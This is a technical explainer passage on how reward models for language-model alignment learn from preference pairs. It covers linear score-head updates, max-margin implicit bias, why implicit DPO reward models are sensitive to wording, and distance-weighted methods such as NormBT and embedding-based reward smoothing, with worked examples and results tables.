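An unseen response gains reward if its embedding has a larger dot product with the chosen response's embedding than with the rejected response's, and loses reward if the dot product is smaller. The response's wording affects this change only through its embedding. A French answer can gain from a pair written in English, and two answers with no words in common gain equally if the model gives them the same embedding.

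Because the rule uses dot products rather than distances, the chosen response can lose reward. If h_chosen is (1, 0) and h_rejected is (3, 0), the difference is (−2, 0). The chosen response's reward falls by 2ηg and the rejected response's by 6ηg. The model still improves on this pair because the reward gap grows by 4ηg.

For unseen responses, too, only the gap matters. Between two unseen answers a and b to the same prompt, it changes by

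ηg · (h_a − h_b)·(h_chosen − h_rejected).

Training on the pair therefore raises a's reward relative to b's if a differs from b in roughly the same direction as the chosen response differs from the rejected one.

### An example with correctness and length

The entries of a real embedding come without labels, so take an invented embedding with only two, the first for correctness and the second for length. The chosen response is correct and long, at (1, 2), and the rejected response is wrong and short, at (0, 0). The head starts at zero, so the predicted preference is 50% and g is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the head to

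0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.10).

| Response | Embedding | Reward after the first pair | Reward after both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | (1, 2) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Correct and short | (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Wrong and long | (0, 2) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

After the first pair, a long wrong answer has gained four times as much reward as a short correct one. The annotator may have cared only about correctness, but the label is equally consistent with a preference for length. The head gives length twice the weight of correctness because the two responses are twice as far apart on the length axis. If the embedding measured length in units twice as large, the chosen response would be at (1, 1) and both features would get the same weight. Features that vary more in the base model's embeddings therefore get more weight from each label, whatever the annotator's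 reasons.

Now add a second pair, in which the annotator prefers a short correct answer at (1, 0) to a long wrong one at (0, 2). The difference is (1, −2). If the model processes both pairs together and adds up their updates, the length components cancel:

0.05 × (1, 2) + 0.05 × (1, −2) = (0.10, 0).

If it processes them one after the other, the head ends at about (0.104, −0.007). The cancellation is slightly off because the model by then ranks the second pair wrongly, which gives that pair a larger weight. Real datasets rarely balance this neatly, since longer responses tend to win more often than they lose.

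### Where many steps lead

Because each embedding has thousands of entries, many different heads may rank every training pair correctly and still disagree about unseen responses. Some of these heads generalise well and others don't, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out, so how well the reward model scores unseen responses depends on which head training finds.

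Suppose that at least one head ranks every training pair correctly, in which case the data are called linearly separable. Doubling such a head doubles every reward gap and lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the head keeps growing. As it grows, the pairs with the smallest gaps take over. At gaps of 2 and 4, the first pair has about 7 times the weight of the second in the update. Once the head has doubled and the gaps are 4 and 8, it has 54 times the weight. Training therefore turns the head towards whatever direction widens the smallest gap. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this ends. The head's direction converges to that of the vector u* that

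minimises ‖u‖² subject to u·(h_chosen − h_rejected) ≥ 1 for every training pair.

This is the maximum-margin direction. Among heads of the same norm, the one pointing this way makes the smallest gap as large as possible. With only the first pair of the example, the direction is (1, 2), so the preference for length stays. With both pairs, it is (1, 0), because tilting the head towards or away from length would narrow one of the two gaps.

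The number of pairs of each kind doesn't affect this limit. If 99 pairs out of 100 have the difference (1, 2) and only one has (1, −2), the maximum-margin direction is still (1, 0), with no weight on length. But training approaches it very slowly. If the head starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.1 and each step averages over all 100 pairs, the head takes roughly 1,400 steps to rank the short correct answer above the long wrong one. It takes about five million steps for correctness to have ten times the weight of length, because the weight on length settles near 1.15 while the weight on correctness grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

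This slowness is general. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) showed that with a fixed step size, the margin approaches its limit at a rate of only 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. More aggressive step sizes can make this much faster. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the head while slowly rotating it.

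The theorem also has conditions that reward models often fail to meet. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that data are very likely to be separable when embeddings have many more entries than there are training examples. Preference datasets often have tens of thousands of pairs, with noisy labels and only a few thousand entries per embedding. If no head fits every pair, the loss generally has a minimum at finite weights, where the number of pairs matters and 99 pairs outweigh one. Developers also tend to train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately and can end up in a different direction. The maximum-margin direction is therefore best read as a tendency of long training on clean data.

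### Why implicit reward models react to wording

An implicit reward model has no score head. Apart from a constant factor, its reward is log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)], where π0 is the starting model. The difference from an explicit model is easiest to see when every response is a single token and the embeddings are fixed, so that training changes only the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one row U_y for each token y, and

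log π(y|x) = U_y·h_x − log Σ_v exp(U_v·h_x).

Here h_x is the embedding of the prompt alone, because the model predicts the token before receiving it as input. The response determines only which row is used. Training on a pair with "yes" chosen and "no" rejected adds a multiple of h_x to the row for "yes", subtracts the same amount from the row for "no", and leaves all other rows unchanged, so the gap between two other tokens, such as "certainly" and "nope", never changes.

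Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 40% for "yes", 30% for "certainly", 20% for "no" and 10% for "nope". A small training step then changes the four rewards in these proportions:

| Token | Starting probability | Relative change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 40% | +0.8 |
| certainly | 30% | −0.2 |
| no (rejected) | 20% | −1.2 |
| nope | 10% | −0.2 |

"Certainly" loses reward even though it means the same as the chosen answer, "yes". Probabilities must add up to one, and the probability of "yes" has risen by more than that of "no" has fallen, so the other responses together must lose probability. An explicit reward model would also increase the reward for "certainly" if its embedding were close to that of "yes".

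Razin and colleagues proved this, assuming fixed embeddings, one-token training responses, a suitably small learning rate, and data that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. On test pairs made of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training, however good the embeddings are. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the maximum-margin head ranks correctly. How much this guarantees depends on the embeddings, because that head may do no better than chance if they are badly organised.

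With longer responses, the update compares every position in the unseen response with every position in the chosen one. For each combination it multiplies the dot product of the embeddings of the two contexts, meaning the text before each token, by a coefficient. For token a in the unseen response and token b in the chosen one, the coefficient is

ρ = 1[a = b] − p(a | context of b) − p(b | context of a) + Σ_v p(v | context of a)·p(v | context of b),

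where 1[a = b] is one if the tokens are the same and zero otherwise. The update adds up these terms and subtracts the corresponding sum for the rejected response. If the tokens match, ρ is positive and the model behaves much like an explicit one. If they differ, ρ can be negative, and it tends to be most negative when each token would have fitted well in the other's place. That is a fair description of synonyms. With the probabilities in the table and identical contexts, ρ is 0.5 for "yes" with "yes", −0.4 for "certainly" with "yes", and only −0.2 for "nope" with "yes". Raising the probability of a chosen response can therefore lower the reward of a good paraphrase of it.

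### Paraphrases and new subjects

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) and several other papers reported that implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones. To test whether wording was the cause, Razin and colleagues began with a simple task. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen replies agreed, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". After training on 80 prompts, both kinds of model ranked these replies perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. The team then changed the wording of the replies, using phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%. The base models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and training updated all their layers.

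The results here fit the theory of the maximum-margin head well. A head computed from the embeddings of the untrained base models ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them correctly for the others.

A score of 2% is much worse than the 50% in the theorem, which covers only single tokens. Negative coefficients can explain a reversal, but the wording may also have contributed. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My response", and two of the four rejected replies in training begin with "My judgement". Training that makes "My" a less likely opening would lower the reward of the agreeing paraphrases. The model would still be relying on tokens, but the 2% would be a poor guide to how often an ordinary paraphrase reverses a ranking.

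The team's larger experiment is more informative on that point. The team trained each of six instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, both as an explicit and as an implicit reward model on the same 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the chat dataset with GPT-4 labels. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. Both kinds of model fitted more than 99% of the training pairs, so the differences come from generalisation.

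| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| *Average of the three reworded sets* | *66.5%* | *60.2%* |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
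| *Average of the three new subjects* | *62.1%* | *72.0%* |

Each test set has only 200 pairs, so a difference of three points, as in French, could easily be due to chance. The ten-point leads on the original and paraphrased responses are more convincing. The wording of the original test responses is also new to the models, which may be why the explicit models lead there too. But the explicit models still lost 6.5 points on paraphrases that should have kept the meaning intact, so their embeddings must encode more about a text than its meaning.

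The implicit models do better on new subjects, which is harder to explain. Their whole advantage comes from the two RewardBench sets, while the two kinds of model tie on RewardMATH, another set of maths problems. The lead on code appeared again when the team trained on 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH instead of chat, with 74.0% for the implicit models against 60.4% for the explicit ones. RewardBench maths was this time a familiar subject in a new writing style, and the result reversed, with 98.8% for the explicit models and 51.5% for the implicit ones. Training on maths helped neither kind with chat, where both scored below 50%.

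Razin and colleagues don't establish what causes the reversal. Formatting in RewardBench reveals some of the right answers, so a model that is sensitive to particular tokens could score well without judging any maths. That sensitivity could also help a model detect real errors in code. A correct program and a buggy one may differ by a single operator, which could barely move the embedding of the whole text but sharply change the probability of one token. The experiments don't test either explanation, but they do rule out the claim that explicit reward models always generalise better. Which type generalises better depends on whether the new responses differ from the training data in wording or in subject.

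### Is the problem that writing is harder than judging?

An older explanation was that an implicit reward model both generates and scores responses. It can raise a response's reward only by making the response more probable, so it seems to need to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. Where writing is harder than checking, as with proofs, it should do worse than a model that only has to check.

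Razin and colleagues showed that this argument fails. A new model can be made from any starting model by tripling the probability of every correct answer, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward higher than that of every incorrect one by exactly ln 3 times the constant factor, so the new model tells them apart perfectly. But if the starting model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new one does so at most three times in a billion.

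The proof shows only that such a model exists, so the team also tested whether training can find one. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Finding such a route is a classic hard problem, though checking a proposed one is easy. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points each, the implicit models judged new routes correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models. The implicit models never produced a valid route when prompted for one. The difficulty of generating responses may still limit DPO as a way to train policies, since policies have to generate them.

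The team tested two other possible causes of the gap, using an 8-billion-parameter model. An implicit model uses the embeddings of half-finished responses at every token, so the team gave an explicit model the average embedding of all the response's tokens. The implicit reward also involves dividing by the starting model's probabilities, so they removed the starting model from it. The gap remained in both cases.

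A third design adds a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after the response and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It scored 71.4% on the original UltraFeedback responses, 66.6% on the reworded ones and 61.6% on new subjects, close to the ordinary explicit models each time. Like an implicit model, it has no separate score head and computes its reward from token probabilities, but it always uses the same token, predicted from an embedding of the complete response. This suggests that implicit models have trouble because their reward depends on the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

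### How much do fixed embeddings already contain?

This theory assumes fixed embeddings. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reusing Embeddings* that reward models trained on fixed embeddings work well enough for much of reward model research. They ran the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2B once over all the responses, stored the embeddings, and trained small scoring models on them. The scoring models were either neural networks with fewer than 0.6 million parameters or sets of decision trees. Neither type is linear, so the update rule doesn't apply exactly, but like linear models, they can use only the information in the stored embeddings.

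Training a reward model on embeddings takes far less time than fine-tuning a language model. With 10,000 examples, training took 28 seconds for the small network and 8 seconds for the trees on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B took 79 minutes on a graphics card, even with a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Once the embeddings exist, scoring a million test responses typically takes less than a minute, whereas a 2-billion-parameter reward model can need more than 100 hours on graphics cards to score six million. The team trained 12,000 models in less than a day to check an earlier finding that averaging several reward models protects against reward hacking. The finding held, though the benefit shrank when only about 5% of the labels were wrong.

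On prompts about harmlessness, the embedding-based models consistently matched the fine-tuned ones. They also matched or beat them when labels were scarce or when about 45% of the labels were wrong. On prompts about helpfulness, the fine-tuned models did better once there were plenty of accurate labels. Plausibly, Gemma's embeddings already separate harmful from harmless text clearly, while helpfulness depends on many qualities that the embeddings capture only after fine-tuning. The labels came from existing reward models, not people, so the results show how well one model can imitate another.

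Reward models built on fixed embeddings can also perform poorly. *OR Else* (2026) trained a head of about a million parameters on a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to four bits per weight. After three passes over 8,000 training pairs, the reward model ranked only 60–61% of those same pairs correctly. The small model, the compression or the short training could each explain the low accuracy.

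In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a linear head on frozen embeddings of images and text made a strong reward model. Retraining the head on checked outputs of the policy made it better at picking the policy's best caption but lowered its accuracy on benchmarks. The update rule may explain both results, because a head learns the directions in which its training pairs differ, and one policy's outputs may differ in other ways than a benchmark's pairs do.

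### Distance between embeddings and the reward gap

For a linear head, the reward gap and the representation distance have a simple relationship:

|reward gap| = ‖u‖ × distance × |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the head and the difference of the two embeddings. Responses with nearly identical embeddings must get nearly identical rewards. Distant responses can get different rewards, but they need not, because the difference may be at right angles to the head.

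In practice, responses whose embeddings are farther apart tend to have larger reward gaps. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) measured correlations of 0.87, 0.86 and 0.71 between distance and the size of the reward gap in three reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Part of this correlation follows from the formula. But the head could ignore thousands of directions in embeddings of this size, so the high correlations suggest that much of the difference between two responses' embeddings in a trained reward model is related to what the model rewards.

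*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) reports a similar relationship, but the formula can't explain it because the hidden states compared came from the policy, not the reward model. Responses with more similar hidden states had closer rewards. On average, two chosen responses or two rejected ones were also more alike than a chosen and a rejected one, and this difference grew in deeper layers. The paper's method feeds these hidden states into the score head during reinforcement learning so that the rewards can adapt as the policy changes. This raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5 to 8 percentage points. However, the head's new training pairs are made from the responses that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest. They contain no new human judgements, so training on them could reinforce a mistaken preference as easily as a sound one.

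Distances between embeddings can also indicate quality when no single direction does. *Silence the Judge* (2026) examined the final hidden states of a small model's solutions to school maths problems and found that distances separated good reasoning from bad by a factor of about four. The solutions formed a dense core with a scattered periphery. A linear head can separate the two groups only if the scattered solutions lie mostly to one side of the core.

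Li and colleagues use distances to clean up noisy rewards. Their method applies to algorithms such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. A response's advantage is the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If two nearly identical responses get very different rewards, at least one of the rewards is probably wrong. The method gives each pair of responses a weight K_ij = exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance between their embeddings in the reward model and s is the median distance in the group. It then replaces the rewards r with

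(I + λL)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix, λ sets the amount of smoothing, and L is a matrix built from the weights, with the sum of each response's weights on the diagonal and −K_ij everywhere else. The new rewards stay near the old ones, while responses with similar embeddings move towards each other. For instance, let two responses have a weight of 1 between them and no connection to the rest of the group. With λ = 1, rewards of 2.0 and 0.8 become 1.6 and 1.2.

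With an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the smoothed rewards raised GRPO's win rate from 51.5% to 57.8% on the benchmark Arena-Hard and from 35.9% to 44.2% on AlpacaEval, both judged by GPT-4 models. Shuffling the embeddings among the responses made the results worse than plain GRPO, so the gain depends on which responses have embeddings close together. Using distances between the policy's hidden states helped less than using distances in the reward model.

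One of the baselines shows how noisy these scores are. It moves every reward the same fraction of the way towards the group's average. GRPO, as the paper defines it, then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes the change almost exactly. These runs should have matched plain GRPO, yet their win rates on AlpacaEval ranged from 34.0% to 36.1%. The gains with Qwen are far larger than this spread, but with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the method raised GRPO's AlpacaEval win rate by only half a point.

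Smoothing by distance also assumes that close responses deserve similar rewards. In the invented example, the short correct answer at (1, 0) is closer to the short wrong one at (0, 0) than to the long correct one at (1, 2). Smoothing would pull the rewards of a right and a wrong answer together because both are short. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps less when the embeddings contain little information about preferences. The gains were smallest with the reward model that had the lowest correlation, although three reward models are too few to establish a trend.

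### What changes when training updates the embeddings

Most developers update every layer along with the head, as *CRISP* (2026) does with reward models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters that judge cultural propriety. The change in an unseen response's reward then has a second part:

ηg · [h·(h_chosen − h_rejected) + k_chosen − k_rejected].

Each k is the dot product of two gradients. One is the direction of change in the layers' weights that raises the unseen response's reward fastest, and the other is the same for the chosen or rejected response. k is large when the same changes raise both rewards. Unlike the first part, k depends on the network's whole architecture and cannot be read directly from the embeddings.

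If the head starts at zero, both k terms are zero in the first step, because moving an embedding can't change the reward while the head's weights are all zero. The invented example would therefore give the same result even if all layers were trained. As the head's weights grow, the k terms have more influence, and training can enlarge a feature that the base model barely represented or shrink one that led to wrong rewards. That may be how fine-tuning overtook stored embeddings on helpfulness. Fine-tuning can also damage features that weren't needed to fit the pairs, so some methods add a penalty to regularise the hidden states. The maximum-margin theorem no longer predicts where the head will end up, because the points the head has to separate move during training.

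Razin and colleagues argue that the extra terms don't cancel the mechanism they found with fixed embeddings, because explicit and implicit models differed as predicted in experiments that trained every layer. But those runs lasted only about 300 steps (five passes over 2,000 pairs in batches of 32), with learning rates a tenth to a twentieth of those in *CRISP*. The embeddings may therefore have stayed close to their values in the base model, and longer training at higher rates could depart further from the simple rule.

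## Why do some comparisons change the reward model more than others?

Training on a preference pair moves the score head in the direction h_chosen − h_rejected. The size of the step grows with the prediction error g, which is one minus the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly count for more. It also grows with the representation distance, which is the distance between the two responses' embeddings. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Distance Distracts* that this dependence on distance is a flaw in the Bradley–Terry loss, because it makes training neglect pairs of responses that look alike but differ in one decisive way. They call this representation distance bias and propose a modified loss, NormBT, to correct it.

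### Error times distance

For a single pair, the length of the loss gradient at the score head is exactly

‖gradient‖ = g · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

When the model scores the two responses in a pair as tied, g is 0.5. If the embeddings are 0.2 apart in one tied pair and 4 apart in another, the head gradients are 0.1 and 2, so the distant pair moves the head twenty times as far for the same error. Because g never exceeds 1, the close pair's gradient stays below 0.2 even if the model ranks that pair completely wrongly. The distant pair's gradient stays above 0.2 until the model predicts the annotator's choice with 95% confidence.

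The score head is a tiny part of the network, and for the layers below it Xie and colleagues have only an upper bound. Let J be the matrix that describes how a response's embedding reacts to small changes in those layers' weights. They assume that the J matrices of the two responses differ by at most L times the distance between the embeddings, for some constant L. The gradient for the whole network then has a length of at most

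g · √(1 + L²‖u‖²) · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

Under this assumption, close pairs can't produce large updates, though distant pairs may still produce small ones. But the assumption is strong, because it implies that every change in the weights affects two texts with identical embeddings in the same way. A network could compute the same embedding from two texts in different ways, and training could then still make their embeddings differ.

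In practice, distance seems to be a good guide to how much a comparison changes the reward model. Xie and colleagues compared it with the length of the reward gap's gradient over the whole network and found a correlation of 0.93 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 a little later.

### One wrong letter

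A typical safety pair in RewardBench sets a refusal against an answer that complies with a harmful request. The two responses may not share a single sentence, so their embeddings are far apart. A coding pair can differ by one letter. In one example, the task is to write a function that returns the largest prime factor of a non-prime number n. For every j that divides n, the correct program checks whether j is prime. The wrong program checks whether n is prime, which it never is, so the function always returns 1. The rest of the text is identical, including the end, where the model reads off the embedding. This pair would produce a small update even if a programmer could label it with complete confidence.

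Xie and colleagues found the same pattern across the benchmark. Reasoning pairs, which cover maths and code, had the smallest distances between responses and the smallest gradients on average, while the responses in Safety and Chat pairs were much farther apart. Among pairs with similar reward gaps, and therefore similar errors, the gradient still grew with distance.

Whether this is a bias is debatable. A distant pair provides more information about a linear head, because comparing nearly identical embeddings reveals little about which directions matter to annotators. The Fisher information grows with the square of the distance. If rewards were linear in fixed embeddings and labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, reweighting the pairs would generally make the estimated head less precise. The imbalance also corrects itself with enough training, since the errors on distant pairs shrink first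 and the close pairs then dominate the updates.

But reward models rarely train for that long. Suppose the two example pairs appear in every batch, the embeddings stay fixed, the head starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. Suppose also that the embedding differences for the two pairs are at right angles, so that training on one pair doesn't affect the prediction for the other. The predicted preference reaches 75% after two steps for the distant pair and after about 775 steps for the close one. Xie and colleagues trained for one pass over 80,000 pairs, or roughly 310 steps. Training for longer can cause overfitting, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found when they trained their 70-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry models for more than one pass.

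### NormBT step by step

NormBT gives each pair a weight that offsets its distance. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model computes the embeddings of both responses, as usual, and the distance between them.
2. The pair's weight is the running mean distance divided by the pair's own distance, w = μ/‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero.
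3. The pair's loss is −w log σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap. Training treats w as a constant, so it can't lower the loss through the weight by moving the embeddings apart.
4. The running mean becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the average distance in the current batch.

With a running mean of 2.1, the close pair in the example gets a weight of 10.5 and the distant pair a weight of 0.525. The head gradient is then 1.05 for each pair.

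Even when the gradients are equal, the reward gap grows faster for the distant pair, because moving the head a given length along a pair's difference changes the gap in proportion to the distance between the pair's embeddings. The distant pair's gap initially grows 400 times as fast as the close pair's under plain Bradley–Terry, and 20 times as fast under NormBT. With NormBT, the distant pair in the example needs four steps to reach 75%, while the close pair needs about 74 steps. Making both gaps grow at the same initial rate would require dividing the plain Bradley–Terry gradient by the square of the distance.

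### How much does it help?

Xie and colleagues trained the two base models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. One was a random sample of Unified-Feedback, which pools several public datasets, and the other was the curated Skywork-Reward-Preference. They updated all layers and extensively tuned the learning rate of the plain Bradley–Terry baseline. The table gives NormBT's gain over that baseline on RewardBench, in percentage points.

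| Base model and data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +2.3 |
| Gemma, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Llama, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 | +1.2 |

(The paper prints a baseline average of 75.24 for Llama on Unified-Feedback, but the four category scores average 74.70, which is the figure used here.)

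Reasoning improved in every setting, by 5.3 points on average, and no other category improved consistently. The lack of progress on Chat-Hard is unexpected, because those pairs are also meant to require fine distinctions. With Unified-Feedback, the baselines ranked only 40% and 50% of them correctly, no better than chance, and NormBT didn't help. Larger updates don't help if the training data don't contain the distinctions the model needs to learn. When the team repeated the comparison with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, Reasoning improved by 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the gain is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

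Among the benchmark pairs that only one of the two Gemma models ranked correctly, NormBT's advantage was greatest where the embeddings were close together, as the theory predicts. But reasoning pairs, which include code, also tend to have close embeddings, so an improvement on code for any other reason would produce much the same pattern. Comparing close and distant pairs within one category would be a better test.

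The most detailed comparisons used Gemma and Unified-Feedback.

| Training method | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 75.4 | 72.2 |
| Margin inside the loss | 73.0 | 71.2 |
| Loss multiplied by preference strength | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Label smoothing (every label softened to 0.9) | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation | 74.4 | 72.2 |
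| NormBT | 80.7 | 73.6 |
| NormBT without the running mean | 65.0 | 67.8 |
| NormBT with cosine similarity | 75.4 | 71.9 |
| NormBT with embeddings averaged over all tokens | 71.0 | 69.7 |
| NormBT with label smoothing | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| NormBT with preference strength | 80.8 | 73.4 |

Gradient clipping, a standard technique that caps the length of the combined gradient, achieves about half of NormBT's gain in Reasoning. The distance has to be computed from the last token's embedding, which makes sense because the head receives that vector. Removing the running mean makes the results much worse, but this may be weak evidence about the idea itself, because every weight then depends on the overall scale of the embeddings. That has much the same effect as changing the learning rate.

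Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation penalises batches whose rewards don't sum to zero, which discourages extreme scores. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They found that Bradley–Terry training makes the lengths of hidden states vary too much, which they blame for reward models generalising badly. In their own tests with 8-billion-parameter models, the method added more than 5 points on complex tasks, but it brought no improvement in the tests discussed here.

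NormBT's gain in Reasoning hardly carried over to other benchmarks. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.8% in maths and stayed at 50%, or chance, in code. The average on RewardBench 2 rose more, from 30.1% to 34.2%. All six categories improved, and the largest gain, about 8 points, was in judging whether responses followed precise instructions. Some of the right answers in the original RewardBench can be identified from their formatting, so part of the five-point gain may be specific to that benchmark.

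Xie and colleagues also used the Gemma reward models for best-of-n sampling, with up to about 400 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the whole of Unified-Feedback scored the chosen responses, and those picked with NormBT scored higher than those picked with any of the Bradley–Terry baselines.

Xie and colleagues also didn't test larger models, where correcting distance bias may help less. The 70-billion-parameter model that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained with the plain loss on fewer than 7,000 pairs scored 97.9% on RewardBench's Reasoning category, so any distance bias didn't prevent a high score there. The choice of optimiser could matter too, since Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while many developers use Adam.

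### Subtle errors and bad labels

Two responses can be a small distance apart because they differ only by a decisive error, like the wrong letter, or because they are practically the same, which makes the label nearly random. NormBT gives more weight to both kinds of pair. If the label on the close pair in the example is wrong, NormBT increases the head gradient in the wrong direction from 0.1 to 1.05.

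Xie and colleagues argue that near-ties are rare in their data because the datasets are curated and they removed pairs with equal ratings. Neither measure would catch a wrong label on a pair with slightly different ratings. They list noisy labels and near-duplicates as a limitation, but none of their experiments adds either one, so they leave the main objection to NormBT untested.

Noise levels differ widely between datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool that flagged 6% of the labels in UltraFeedback as suspicious, compared with 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which both have human labels. The flagged labels in HH-RLHF and SHP probably include honest disagreement and texts that are hard to judge. Still, a method that is safe on one dataset may not be safe on another.

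Labeling mistakes are also likely to be concentrated among near-ties. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats this as more realistic than uniform noise, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a wrong label depend on how the two responses are related. Wrong labels could do the most damage in the category where NormBT helps most. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced some training labels with random ones, accuracy fell further on Reasoning and Chat-Hard than on Safety.

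A proper test would corrupt the labels of close pairs and compare NormBT with the plain loss. It should measure more than accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which labels were randomly swapped in the training data for reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Accuracy and the average reward gap didn't deteriorate together, so measuring accuracy alone can miss the effect of bad labels.

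Pan and colleagues treat close embeddings in nearly the opposite way. Their method compares the label on each individually labelled response with the rewards that the model predicts for responses with similar embeddings, then leaves out a preset share of the data that fits worst. This should remove many random mistakes. But if a response differs from correct code only by a one-letter bug, the filter could flag its label as a mistake and might then discard the kind of example that NormBT emphasises.

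DPO training can make the chosen response less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) links this effect to pairs whose chosen and rejected responses have similar hidden states. Giving these close pairs more weight could make the displacement worse, so NormBT's results for explicit reward models may not transfer to DPO.

### Weighting by distance or by preference strength

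Annotators can supply some of the information that distance lacks. Someone who grades the correct program "much better" indicates that the small difference matters. The next table gives the head gradients for four invented pairs, all with an error of 0.5. The strength multiplier is 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", and the running mean is again 2.1.

| Pair | Distance | Plain | Strength | NormBT | Both |
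|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code and a one-letter bug, "much better" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 3.15 |
| Two near-identical answers, "slightly better" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Refusal and harmful compliance, "much better" | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.05 | 3.15 |
| Two good but very different poems, "slightly better" | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Weighting by strength gives the bug more effect on the model than the near-tie, but both still have much less effect than the distant pairs. NormBT lets close pairs affect the model as much as distant ones, but it treats the bug and the near-tie alike. Using both weights makes the gradient depend on the error and the reported strength, which seems to combine the advantages of the two methods. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also expect strength weighting to reduce the influence of wrong labels, because they think annotators make more mistakes on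 slight preferences.

In the Gemma experiments, though, adding preference strength to NormBT made almost no difference. The Reasoning score rose from 80.7% to 80.8%, and the average fell slightly. Strength was measured there as the difference between separate ratings of the two responses, which can miss preferences that annotators express when they compare responses directly.

Direct grades have also given mixed results. In the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 models, weighting by strength raised accuracy from 80.3% to 83.5% on Chat-Hard and from 90.5% to 93.2% on Safety, but lowered it from 97.9% to 96.0% on Reasoning. If annotators mostly gave their strongest grades to pairs that were already far apart, the weighting would have increased the imbalance between distant and close pairs. That might explain the drop, but Wang, Bukharin and colleagues didn't measure the distances.

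## Can one score represent people who disagree, and does a richer embedding help?

A reward model may be unable to fit its data even when the labels contain no errors, because it must give each response a single number. Suppose three equal-sized groups of annotators compare three correct answers to "Why does bread go stale?" Answer A is one sentence, B explains the chemistry in detail, and C focuses on how to store the loaf.

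| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

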